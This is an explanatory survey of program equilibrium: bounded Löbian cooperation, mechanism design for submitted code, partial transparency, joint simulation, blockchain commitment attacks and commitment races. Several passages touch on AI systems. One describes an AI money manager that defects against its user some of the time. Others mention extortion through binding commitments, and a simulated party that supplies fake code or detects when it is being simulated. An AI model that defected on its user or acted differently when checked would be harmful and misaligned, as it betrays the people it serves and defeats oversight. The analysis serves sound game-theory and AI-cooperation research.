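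The same problem affects PrudentBot, which earlier researchers had defined only for unlimited proof searches. It cooperates if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other would defect against an unconditional defector. It therefore takes advantage of programs that cooperate with everyone. Critch and colleagues asked whether a version with a length limit exists, and Duclaux and colleagues built one. It cooperates with a copy of itself or with DUPOC if the proofs that searches have failed are short enough, and otherwise both programs defect.

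Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean 4, a programming language in which a small core program verifies every step of a proof. They examined all 78 pairings of 12 programs, settled 69, and showed that the other 9 depend on the unsolved problem. The code runs to about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models. About 96,000 lines support a single step, which shows that the system can check its own proofs with limited resources, something Critch and colleagues had assumed. Lean can't verify that the definitions describe the intended programs, so readers still have to check the ten definitions that underlie all the results.

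### A third, more harmful action

Real disputes often have more than two levels of hostility, so Critch and colleagues propose a game in which players can also *encroach*, which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 encroaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | −2, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
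| **Player 1 encroaches** | 4, −2 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Encroaching is best for each player whatever the other does, so if the players can't read each other's code, both encroach and get 0. A sensible program would first try to prove mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and encroach only if it could prove neither. Critch and colleagues ask for a program that cooperates with DUPOC and reaches mutual defection with a program that encroaches unless it finds a proof of defection.

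Nobody seems to have built such a program yet. It is unclear how to apply Löb's theorem when the second search has to depend on the failure of the first, possibly in both programs. Duclaux and colleagues' findings suggest that this will be hard, because their methods cannot always prove that a search has failed, though they analysed only the prisoner's dilemma.

### From programs to firms and states

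Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could use these results by means of a "cooperative affidavit". Two institutions first adopt policies like DUPOC's, so that each will cooperate once it knows that the other will. Each then inspects the other's policies, culture and staff. They attach the findings to a signed document, which argues:

1. This document and its records are a self-fulfilling prediction that both institutions will cooperate.
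2. Members of both institutions can read it, so they can tell that the other institution will cooperate.
3. Each institution's policy is to cooperate once it reaches that conclusion.
4. Both institutions will therefore cooperate.

The affidavit serves the same purpose as giving two DUPOCs the finished proof instead of making them search for it. It is not a contract and contains no penalties. The argument is circular, but the bounded theorem shows that some circular arguments are valid.

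It does not show that this one is. Critch and colleagues only conjecture that Löb's theorem has a proof as direct as the affidavit. Firms and states also lack several things the theorem relies on.

A DUPOC checks every possible proof up to its limit, so it cannot miss one within that limit, but a board of directors can read the affidavit and remain unconvinced. If it suspects that the other board is unconvinced too, it has good reason not to cooperate. Two boards that each have a policy of cooperating once convinced may therefore both cooperate, or neither may.

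Programs also read each other's exact code, while inspectors may miss unwritten habits or see only what their hosts show them. Critch and colleagues hope that partial knowledge will be enough. They describe a version of DUPOC that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with at least that probability. With q = 0.9, two such programs both cooperate at least 80% of the time. But each program still knows the other's code perfectly, and the only uncertainty comes from their random choices.

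A program also cannot depart from its code, whereas managers can overrule a written policy after the inspectors have left. Critch imagines two DUPOC-like programs that run in separate rooms and print their decisions at the same moment. Neither could gain by printing "defect" at the last second, when the other could no longer react, because a program that would do this has different code, and the other would have found no proof that it would cooperate.

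Critch and colleagues say that the theorem applies only to reasoners that can express statements about numbers and computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and the resources they require. The researchers regard these abilities as features of general intelligence, so they expect the results to be relevant to highly capable AI systems that do not use formal proofs.

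The researchers also point out that players need to know a lot about each other even to be confident of reaching an ordinary Nash equilibrium in a game played once. They ask why institutions that can learn that much wouldn't also reveal their commitments and reach a better outcome. One answer is that a commitment like DUPOC's requires each side to know more than what the other is about to do. It must also know how the other would respond to a different policy.

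Self-fulfilling prophecies are hard to identify in practice. Critch and colleagues cite economists who have explained currency crises as self-fulfilling, but they also quote Paul Krugman's warning that it is very difficult to distinguish a crisis that need not have happened from one that reasonable worries made inevitable. It would be just as hard to tell whether two firms cooperated because of an affidavit or would have done so anyway.

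Critch and colleagues recommend that institutions adopt policies like DUPOC's before they reveal how they work. Two institutions with policies like CUPOD's may cooperate only because they don't understand each other well enough to predict defection. If they become transparent, a prediction of defection can become self-fulfilling.

The result for DUPOC against CUPOD strengthens this advice. If only one institution changes its policy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0, so neither has to wait for the other to go first. But an institution with a policy like DUPOC's defects while it cannot read the other's rules, because it can prove nothing about them. If both institutions change their policies long before they let each other read their rules, they will defect against each other until then.

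## Designing a mechanism that receives source code

Institutions with policies like DUPOC's have to decide for themselves when to let others read their rules. If players submit programs to a common platform instead, the platform's designer makes that decision for them. The designer has to settle:

- what each program can see of the others
- whether the players submit at the same time or in turn
- whether the programs can read a shared random source
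- what happens if a program does not halt
- whether players may stay out

### How the rules change the equilibria

In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If neither program can read the other, both players defect, as in the base game. They also defect if only player 2's program can read the other. Player 1's program then acts the same way whatever player 2 submits, so player 2 does best to defect, and player 1 does best to defect too.

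The designer could also let players choose whether to make their code readable. According to Critch and colleagues, Kalai and colleagues' model allows this. In Tennenholtz's model, programs can randomise as they run, whereas in Kalai and colleagues' model the devices are fixed and the players randomise over which one to submit.

If the players submit in turn, the first has an advantage. Player 1 can submit "if the other program is 'always cooperate', cooperate with a probability just over 1/3; otherwise defect". Player 2 then averages just over 1 by submitting "always cooperate" and at most 1 with any other program. If Player 2 submits "always cooperate", Player 1 averages about 4.33. Simultaneous submission allows nearly the same outcome, but it also allows payoffs of 3 each, or the unequal payoffs with the players' roles reversed.

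In the battle of the sexes with payoffs of (3, 1) and (1, 3), a shared coin raises the best equal payoff from 1 to 2. The platform should toss the coin after all players have submitted their programs, because a player who saw an unfavourable result beforehand could submit a program that ignores the coin and always chooses that player's favourite place.

The mechanism also needs a rule for programs that never halt. Suppose the platform stops all programs after a minute, and both players in the prisoner's dilemma submit "run the other program and copy its action", so neither program finishes. If an unfinished program counts as defecting, each player gets 1, although either could get 3 by submitting "always cooperate" instead. If it counts as cooperating, each gets 3, but a player can exploit this with a program that waits until the last second and then defects. The other program is still simulating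 the wait when time runs out, so it counts as cooperating and the defector gets 5. Defection is the safer default, but players then need programs that can end their own simulations, such as Oesterheld's.

The value of a right to stay out depends on whether the other programs still run. If they do, they can treat a missing text as a mismatch and punish it, so a player who stays out can count only on the minimax payoff. If staying out cancels the platform for everyone, each player can insist on ordinary play. In the prisoner's dilemma, either rule guarantees a player 1. But for the two neighbours who each get 3 when both are quiet, a right to cancel would rule out the program equilibrium that gives them 2 and 0.

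### Partial transparency

A platform could also reveal only partial information about a program, such as its test results or the company that wrote it. Duclaux and colleagues describe all such disclosure rules with *transparency maps*. Let Σ be the set of programs that players can submit. If the opponent submits program π, player i's program receives τᵢ(π), which lists the probability that it is facing each program in Σ. With full transparency, τᵢ(π) gives π a probability of 1, and with no transparency, τᵢ(π) is the same for every π.

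A player has *undetectable deviations* if they can always change what their program does without changing the signal the opponent's program receives. Formally, for every program π, every input it might receive and every action x, Σ must contain a program that plays x on that input and produces the same signal as π. For example, suppose the platform reveals only which company wrote each program, and every company sells one program that always cooperates and one that always defects. A player can then switch from a company's cooperating program to its defecting one without changing the signal.

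Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, program equilibria lead to exactly the same outcomes as the base game's equilibria, provided nobody randomises. The main part of the proof is short:

1. Take a program equilibrium in which the programs play a₁ and a₂, and let x be player 1's best action against a₂.
2. Player 1 can switch to a program that plays x but looks the same to player 2's program.
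3. Player 2's program receives the same input as before, so it still plays a₂.
4. The switch cannot be profitable in an equilibrium, so a₁ must be as good against a₂ as x is. The same argument applies to player 2.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fails even if only one player can deviate undetectably. By the same argument, that player must defect in equilibrium, and the other player then does best to defect too.

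Testing a program does not necessarily solve this problem. If the platform reveals only how a program acts on certain test inputs, the program's owner can make it act differently on all other inputs. Tests therefore deter cheating only if the program cannot distinguish them from the real game.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues measured the effect of transparency in a prisoner's dilemma with eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD and programs that always cooperate or always defect. Each player scored 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 3 and the other player −1.

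With full transparency, the equilibria fell into three groups. In the first, the players always cooperated, and each submitted DUPOC with a probability of at least 1/9. In the second, they always defected. The third was a single equilibrium in which both players randomised over three programs, mutual cooperation occurred with probability 11/18, and the average payoff was 1.5.

With partial transparency, each program added up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with if it knew it faced them. It cooperated if the total reached a threshold α, its *caution*. DUPOC, for example, cooperates with three of the eight programs. If all eight are equally likely, the total is 3/8, so it cooperates at a caution of 0.2 but not at 0.5. Unlike the original DUPOC, this version can be exploited, because it may cooperate when the actual opponent is one of the other five.

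The researchers used two kinds of signal. *Behavioural* signals treated programs as similar if they acted alike against most opponents, and *syntactic* signals compared the structure of the programs' code. The transparency level t was the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed. They tested 101 values of t from 0 to 1, each with nine levels of caution.

At a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency (t) was 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium existed at 0.48. Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above the threshold. Below it, populations settled on defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency, where they kept cycling.

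From a caution of 0.5 upwards, more cautious programs needed more transparency to cooperate. At 0.5, the transparency threshold was 0.14 for behavioural signals and 0.07 for syntactic ones. At a caution of 1, cooperation required full transparency.

These thresholds apply to one set of payoffs and eight programs, with a level of caution the experimenters chose. They also depend on the assumption that the programs cannot find short proofs that certain searches have failed. When the programs were assumed to be able to find such proofs, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

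### Running all the programs together

A platform can also reveal how programs behave without showing anyone the code. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies a device that simulates the players' interaction and shows them the result before they act.

A single simulation does not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Players who have seen a simulation know they are in the real game, so they defect. Simulated players cannot influence that choice, so they have no reason to cooperate either.

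Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated players watch a simulation too, whose players watch another, and so on. At each level, with a small probability p, the device runs no further simulation and the players act without seeing one. Otherwise, they see what happened at all the levels below before acting. Only the real players' actions affect the payoffs, but no player can tell whether they are real.

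Suppose both players cooperate unless they have seen a defection. A player who always defects gets 5 if the device refuses the first simulation, which happens with probability p, because the other player has seen no defection. Otherwise both defect and each gets 1. The defector averages 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation if p is below 1/2. With p = 0.01, the average is 1.04, and the device runs 99 simulations on average.

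Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, so the folk theorems for repeated games apply. The arrangement also allows unfair agreements. For example, one player could demand the right to defect against a cooperator whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten, and threaten to defect from then on if the other refuses. With p = 0.01, the players' average payoffs would be about 3.2 and 2.7.

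As with correlated programs, players who reach a known maximum number of simulations can safely defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, players one level below then have no future cooperation to protect, so they defect too. The same reasoning applies to every lower level.

Joint simulation also avoids the duplicate runs that separate simulations cause, because the platform runs each program only once per level.

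### Contracts that refer to each other

Laws and company policies are harder to simulate, but they can refer to each other's text. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2009) starts with tax agreements in which a state exempts another state's residents if that state has a "reciprocal" agreement. Each law has to require the other state to have a law like itself, because if one state exempted everyone unconditionally, the other could tax that state's residents without losing the exemption for its own.

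Like Kalai and colleagues' devices, Peters and Szentes's contracts respond to each other instead of to each other's actions. The researchers give every text a number, called its Gödel code, and construct a contract that recognises itself:

1. Write a template with a blank, x: "Find the text with number x and fill its blank with x. Cooperate if the other contract is the result; otherwise defect."
2. Work out the template's own number.
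3. Put that number in the blank. The instructions now produce the completed contract itself, so the contract cooperates only with an exact copy.

The same method lets contracts with different roles refer to each other, for example when one state grants a full exemption and the other a partial one. With several players, the contracts punish a lone deviator, as Tennenholtz's programs do. But if two or more texts differ from the agreed ones, the remaining contracts still act as agreed, so they don't deter a coalition from deviating.

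Celik and Peters note in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that other models avoid an endless regress by restricting which contracts players can use. Peters and Szentes allow any contract that a formal language can define. Each of these contracts has an answer for every text, so there is no halting problem, but a computer cannot evaluate some of them. One example is "cooperate if the other contract is equivalent to mine, however it is worded". A computer can evaluate the self-recognising contracts, so a platform could run them.

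A contract can also let a player choose an action later. A player who signs a contract with no restrictions has in effect stayed out, and can secure at least the minimax payoff against opponents who do not randomise. This leads to a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's.

*Definable and contractible contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) shows that when players have private information, the contracts can in general support fewer outcomes than a central designer can.

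### Promises to pay

Even carefully chosen rules can fail if players can make binding promises of their own. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows how promises to pay can help or hurt. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets −2. Suppose each promises to pay the other 1 for cooperating. A lone defector then has to pay 1 and ends up with 0, the same as under mutual cooperation, so neither player gains by defecting alone.

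The same power causes harm in their version of Chicken:

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest total is 3, when only player 1 swerves. But player 1 can promise to pay player 2 a sum of 20 only in that case, which changes the payoffs to −19 and 22. Going straight is now better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, so player 2 swerves. Player 1 gets 2 instead of 1 and pays nothing, while the total falls from 3 to 2.

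In 2005, Jackson and Wilkie studied games in which players can promise each other payments. As *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012) describes their model, players announce payments that depend on everyone's actions, then play the game with those payments added. According to Geffner and colleagues, Jackson and Wilkie found that some games have an efficient equilibrium without these promises but only inefficient equilibria once all players can make them.

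One remedy is to let any player cancel all the promises before play begins. Geffner and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because the promises are supposed to be binding. They instead propose that players make small promises over several rounds, with a new round only if everyone agrees. In Chicken, player 1 needs to promise more than 11 to make swerving worse than a crash. With a limit of 1 per round, player 2 could stop the process long before player 1's promises reached that total.

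Small steps can also make a good agreement possible. Suppose two players each choose A or B. They get (0, 0) if both choose A, (10, −3) if both choose B, and (−2, −2) otherwise. If player 1 can make only one offer, a payment of 1 is enough to make (B, B) an equilibrium, but it leaves player 2 with −2. With the new method, player 1 can promise 1 in each of six rounds, which raises player 2's payoff to 3 and leaves player 1 with 4. If either player departs from the plan, they stop and both choose A. No single round's promises are large enough to give either player a reason to switch away from (A, A).

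Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, their method can divide the highest total payoff in any way that makes every player better off than in a given equilibrium. The players still have to agree on which division to use.

### Contracts made outside the platform

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain (a shared public record) that can hold money and carry out commitments automatically. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) studies contracts that set each player's action according to the others' actions. The resulting games always have an equilibrium, and some efficient outcomes that are not equilibria of the base game become equilibria.

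*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) analyses games in which players move in turn. A contract removes some of its owner's future moves, which can make credible a threat that would otherwise be empty. In the paper's example, player 1 commits to an outcome that is disastrous for both players unless player 2 chooses the outcome with payoffs of 1 for player 1 and −1 for player 2.

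The order of the contracts matters. With one contract, its owner commits and the others respond, as in Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model of a dominant firm. With two contracts, the first can depend on the second. Moving first is never a disadvantage, because a player can submit an empty contract.

A designer may be unable to predict what these contracts will do. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast method for finding the equilibrium when there are two contracts and players can see all earlier moves. They prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard when the number of contracts is unlimited, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

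In *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) call a game *side contract resilient* if its equilibrium stays the same when players can add their own contracts. They compare two published smart contracts meant to handle the same kind of online sale and find that only one is resilient. In the other, a seller can force a buyer to reject an item that has already arrived, which costs the buyer their deposit.

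*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, also from 2023 and by the same researchers, shows how buyers can use contracts against an auctioneer. Suppose buyers 1, 2 and 3 each want one of two identical items, which they know are worth $6, $8 and $10 to them respectively. The two highest bidders win and pay what they bid. Normally, buyers 2 and 3 each bid just over $6, enough to outbid buyer 1.

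Buyer 3 now publishes a contract: "If the other two commit to bidding one cent, I will bid two cents; otherwise I will bid just over $6." If the other two agree, buyer 3 is sure to win one item, and a lottery decides which of them gets the other. The table leaves out the cents.

| | Ordinary auction | With buyer 3's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | $0 | $3 |
| Buyer 2 | $2 | $4 |
| Buyer 3 | $4 | $10 |
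| Auctioneer | $12 | $0 |

Buyers 1 and 2 both do better by agreeing, but the total value falls from $18 to $17 because buyer 1 sometimes wins an item that buyer 2 values more. If the item were worth only $3 to buyer 1, the attack would fail, since buyer 2 could make $5 in the ordinary auction and would refuse a lottery worth $4.

With the original values, any of the three buyers could lead the attack. Buyer 1 would have to threaten to bid just over $8 and would lose $2 by carrying out the threat, but the contract makes even this threat credible. The leader is certain to get an item while the other two have to draw lots, so every buyer would like to publish a contract first.

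In larger auctions, the leader can win over buyers who value the item unusually highly by promising them items too. Landis and Schwartzbach show that the attack is very likely to be possible when buyers' values are spread evenly over a range and there are fewer than about 1.53 buyers per item. The attack also works in auctions where winners pay the highest losing bid, and against the system that the Ethereum blockchain uses to charge for transactions.

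The attack requires buyers to have a good idea of each other's values. Landis and Schwartzbach consider this assumption reasonable on a blockchain, where pending transactions are public. The auctioneer cannot prevent the attack just by keeping the auction's code simple, because the buyers write and enforce their contracts elsewhere.

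## When being readable is a disadvantage

Buyer 3 in the auction gains by publishing a contract because the other buyers adapt their bids to it. In other games, this kind of adaptation hurts the player whose program is readable. Whether being readable helps or hurts depends on the game and on exactly what the opponent can read.

### Actions, rules and random bits

A program's *decision rule* is its full set of instructions, including the probability with which it takes each action. Its *random bits* are the results of the coin tosses it makes when it runs. Anyone who knows both can work out its *action*. (Private facts, such as the strength of an army, are a separate matter and can stay hidden even if the rule is public.)

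Matching pennies shows why the distinction matters. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices differ and loses 1 if they match. Suppose only player 2 can read the other player's program.

If player 1's program is deterministic (it uses no random bits), it always loses, because player 2 runs it, sees what it will choose and makes the same choice. Complicated code doesn't help. If the program plays heads whenever the thousandth digit of pi is even, player 2 can look up the digit too.

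Player 1 can instead submit "toss a fair coin and play the result". If player 2 can read this rule but can't see how the coin lands, either of player 2's choices wins half the time. Player 1 then averages 0, the same as if neither player could read the other's rule. The coin has to be fair. If it lands heads 60% of the time, player 2 always plays heads, and player 1 averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

| What player 2 can read | Player 1 always plays heads | Player 1 tosses a fair coin |
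|---|---|---|
| The rule | −1 | 0 |
| The rule and the random bits | −1 | −1 |

A shared coin, which doubled the best equal payoff in the battle of the sexes, would therefore be ruinous here.

Player 1 must also toss the coin during play, not beforehand. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. A robot that picks each action with probability 1/3 as it plays is safe from an opponent who can read only its rule. But if its owner instead chooses at random between three robots, one for each action, that always play the same action, the opponent can read the chosen action in the code.

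### When commitment never hurts

In matching pennies, a public rule can at best do no harm, because one player's gain is always the other's loss. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses a game in which it helps:

| | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 goes up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 goes down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Going up is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does. Without commitment, player 2 expects this and goes left, so both get 1. If player 1 submits a readable program that always goes down, player 2 goes right and player 1 gets 2. If the program instead goes down with probability just over 1/2, player 2 still prefers to go right, and player 1 averages almost 2.5.

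Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that commitment of this kind is never a disadvantage in a two-player game. Conitzer gives the intuition:

1. Take player 1's favourite equilibrium of the game without commitment.
2. Player 1 publishes the strategy from that equilibrium, including any lottery.
3. Player 2's equilibrium strategy is still a best reply. If other replies are equally good, suppose that player 2 picks the one player 1 prefers. Player 1 can often ensure this by adjusting the lottery slightly.
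4. Player 1 therefore gets at least the equilibrium payoff, and another rule may pay more.

If player 1 cannot settle the ties, the payoff from commitment may lie anywhere in a range. Von Stengel and Zamir show that this range is no worse for player 1 than the range of equilibrium payoffs without commitment.

The result requires that player 1 can commit to any lottery, and that player 2 reads the rule correctly, cannot see the random bits and chooses the best reply. If player 2 could see the bits in Conitzer's game, going up half the time would earn player 1 only 1.5, because player 2 would go left whenever player 1 went up.

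Player 1 must also be free to choose what to commit to. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* considers a leader who can commit only to certain sets of actions, such as "somewhere between 10 and 20". It finds that the leader does no worse than in the game without commitment if these sets are non-overlapping intervals. With other sets, the leader may get less than the lowest equilibrium payoff of that game.

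Von Stengel and Zamir say that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. For example, suppose players 2 and 3 want to meet at one of two places. If they meet, each gets 1, plus 0.1 if player 1 is at the other place. Player 1 gets 1 for going where they meet. If no player can read another's rule, it is an equilibrium for all three to go to the same place, since player 2 or 3 would miss the meeting by leaving alone. But if players 2 and 3 can read player 1's rule, they can both go wherever player 1 is less likely to be. Player 1 then gets at most 1/2.

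### A program that always gives way

The guarantee covers programs that act the same way whatever they read. A program that adapts to its opponent has no such protection.

In the first version of Chicken, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Suppose you submit the program "read the other program and reply to it as well as possible". If your opponent submits "always go straight", your program swerves, so you get 1 and your opponent gets 4.

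If your opponent could not read your program, going straight would be a gamble, worthwhile only if you were more than 50% likely to swerve. Knowing your rule removes that risk, so your opponent in effect commits first and you respond.

Your opponent gets their favourite equilibrium of ordinary Chicken by committing to go straight. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves more generally that when the best possible commitment is a fixed action, that action and the best reply to it are already an equilibrium, for two-player games without certain kinds of ties. The commitment then only determines which equilibrium the players reach.

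You could avoid exploitation with a program that goes straight if the other program does and swerves otherwise. An opponent who knows this gets 0 by going straight and 3 by swerving, so they swerve and you get 3. But if the opponent has already submitted "always go straight" and cannot change it, you crash and get 0 instead of the 1 you would get by swerving.

A milder policy, as with unfair demands, is to refuse only some of the time. If you go straight against such a program with probability just over 1/4, it averages just under 3 by going straight.

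| Your reply to a program that goes straight | Your payoff if the opponent can adapt | Your payoff if the opponent cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 1 | 1 |
| Always go straight | 3 | 0 |
| Go straight just over 1/4 of the time | 3 | About 0.75 |

Always refusing beats giving way if more than 1/3 of opponents can adapt. Refusing occasionally, at random, requires only a little more than 1/9 of opponents to be able to adapt, but the player's random bits must stay hidden.

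### Commitment races

If the side that gives way loses so much, each side has a reason to commit first. Suppose two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource, but need time to verify what the other has done. Both may commit before either discovers the other's demand, leaving two successors that together demand 120% of the resource and can't back down.

This is a *commitment race*. Committing early helps because an opponent who sees your demand in time can only choose between the remaining 40% and a conflict. But if you wait, you may learn what the other side has done, or discover that your demand was a mistake, while you can still change it.

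A simple model compares locking in a demand with not locking one in. Suppose a conflict leaves both sides with nothing. If only one side locks in a demand for 60% of the resource, the other sees it and accepts 40%. If neither does, they split it equally. Let p be the probability that the other side locks in its demand.

- Locking in now gives you an average of 60(1 − p).
- Waiting gives you an average of 40p + 50(1 − p).

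Locking in is better only if the probability p that the other side locks in is below 1/5. In the equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each locks in 1/5 of the time. For a larger demand of d%, each locks in with probability (d − 50)/50.

| Demand | Each side locks in | Both lock in, causing conflict | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% of the time | 4% of the time | 48% |
| 75% | 50% of the time | 25% of the time | 37.5% |
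| 90% | 80% of the time | 64% of the time | 18% |

The more a side can gain by going first, the more both lose from the race. These figures also assume that each side correctly judges how likely the other is to lock in. If both think the other will probably wait, both lock in and conflict is certain. Submitting programs at the same time does not prevent this, since the players in DiGiovanni and colleagues' Scheduling Game do so and still clash.

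Moving first is not an advantage in every game. In a model of two competing firms, von Stengel finds that either both want to move first or both want to move second.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". For example, an AI system could earn trust by committing to erase private information. But the paper warns that commitments can also enable extortion and brinkmanship, and can leave people unable to intervene when the stakes are high.

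There are several possible ways out of a race:

- **Conditional demands.** Each side could lock in "demand 60%, but only 50% if the other side has also locked in a demand for more than 40%". If both do this and verify each other before acting, they split the resource equally. Against a fixed demand for 60%, the conditional demand still ends in conflict.
- **Refusing to reward speed.** A side could refuse to give way to any demand that its opponent locked in before the two could read each other. This removes the reason to hurry, but only for opponents who expect the refusal.
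- **Not looking.** A side that cannot see an early demand cannot give way to it, so the other side gains nothing by making one. It also cannot avoid a conflict if the other side makes one anyway.
- **Limiting the damage.** A renegotiation clause can make the conflict less harmful without changing either demand.

Each remedy is itself a commitment, so it works best if both sides adopt it before they make any demands.

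### When the reader can make mistakes

So far, we have assumed that anyone who reads a rule understands it correctly. This is a strong assumption for real code. Lin and colleagues point out that no general method can verify what an arbitrary program does.

*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) finds that the advantage of moving first disappears if the second player sees the first player's move with even slight noise. To see why, suppose that in Conitzer's game player 1 chooses up or down and player 2 sees the choice correctly 99% of the time.

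If player 2 is sure that player 1 goes down, player 2 will treat any sighting of "up" as an error and go right anyway. Player 1 can then go up and get 3 instead of 2, so going down for certain is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium without randomisation is the original one, in which both get 1.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, show that this result depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. In the example, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 goes down 99% of the time. Player 2 always goes right after seeing "down", and does so about 49% of the time after seeing "up". When player 2 sees "up", the signal is equally likely to be genuine or an error, so player 2 can't dismiss it. Player 1 averages 1.99, almost as much as with perfect observation.

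Laboratory evidence also suggests that commitment can survive some noise. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game similar to Bagwell's, each with a different signal quality. Experienced players did not behave as Bagwell's result predicts.

### Paying to simulate an opponent

Reading a program can also cost money. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do.

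In the main example, Alice considers letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the system cooperates, she and Bobble split a profit of $50,000. If it defects, Bobble takes everything. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | The system cooperates | The system defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

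If Alice cannot simulate Bobble's system, she walks out. Now suppose Bobble shares enough code for her to simulate it for $7,000. Alice and Bobble cannot cooperate all the time, since if the system always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it without checking. Bobble would then gain by making it defect.

In the new equilibrium, Bobble defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it. Alice averages 16.25 whether she simulates (0.93 × 25 − 7) or not (0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100). Bobble averages 25 whether it cooperates or defects (150/6). Both do better than if Alice walked out, although walking out is still an equilibrium.

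If the simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would still use it 5/6 of the time, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent. But the system would defect only 1% of the time, and Alice would average $23,750.

In a *generalised trust game*, both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to a fixed action. In every such game, apart from some with ties, simulation provably creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, as long as simulating reduces the simulator's payoff only slightly.

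In other games, simulation can hurt either player or both:

- **The simulated player loses.** In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, such as matching pennies, only the simulator can benefit.
- **The simulator loses.** In Chicken, suppose someone pays player 1 to simulate player 2. Player 1 always does so and replies as well as possible, so player 2 goes straight. Player 1's favourite equilibrium, in which player 2 swerves, disappears.
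- **Both lose.** Two partners can earn 100 each from a business, and player 2 then protects the money with a four-letter password. If player 1 can cheaply simulate the choice of password, player 1 will steal the money. Player 2 expects this and refuses to start the business.

Player 2 has to keep the password secret but could safely reveal the rule for choosing it, "pick four letters at random". Readability can also hurt both players when there is no secret, as when two CUPODs find the proofs that make them defect.

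### When seeing only the rule is too little

The later study by Kovařík and colleagues shows that letting opponents read the rule but not the random bits can destroy trust. In its version of the trust game, Alice chooses whether to trust Bob's robot. If she trusts it and it cooperates, they get 20 each. If it defects, she loses 100 and he gains 100. She can pay 2 to learn the robot's probability of cooperating, but not what it will do.

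Suppose Bob's robot always cooperates. He can lower the probability of cooperation to 99% without losing Alice's trust, and can keep lowering it until it reaches 100/120, or 83.3%. At 83.3%, trusting the robot gains her nothing on average, so she would not recover the 2 she has to pay to read the rule. She therefore doesn't read it, Bob has no reason to let the robot cooperate, and she walks out.

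This does not contradict von Stengel and Zamir's theorem. If Alice could read the rule at no cost, Bob would average about 33 by committing to just over 83.3%. But Alice has no reason to pay to read a commitment that leaves her with almost nothing.

Kovařík and colleagues find that Bob behaves better if Alice has a good alternative. Suppose she can trust him partially. Both then get 10 if his robot cooperates, but if it defects, she loses 25 and he gains 25. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, she switches to partial trust and he earns less, so he has a reason to keep the rate at 88%. Full trust is then worth about 5.9 to her. If the cost of reading is low enough, this more than covers it, and there is an equilibrium that benefits both players.

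The researchers prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether this kind of simulation adds an equilibrium better for both players, so there is no known quick way to tell in general which games benefit.

Both studies assume that the simulator always chooses the best reply, so it never carries out a threat that would lower its own payoff. This excludes the refusals to swerve that could protect a driver in Chicken. They also assume that only one side can simulate. In practice, the other side might supply fake code, change its code afterwards or build a system that can recognise when it is being simulated.

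### A test for a new game

To judge whether you should reveal your decision rule, work through these questions:

1. What would you get if nobody could read your program?
2. What could you get with a public rule? For each lottery over your actions, find the reader's best reply and your resulting payoff, then take the highest.
3. Can the reader see your random bits? If so, repeat the second step with fixed actions only.
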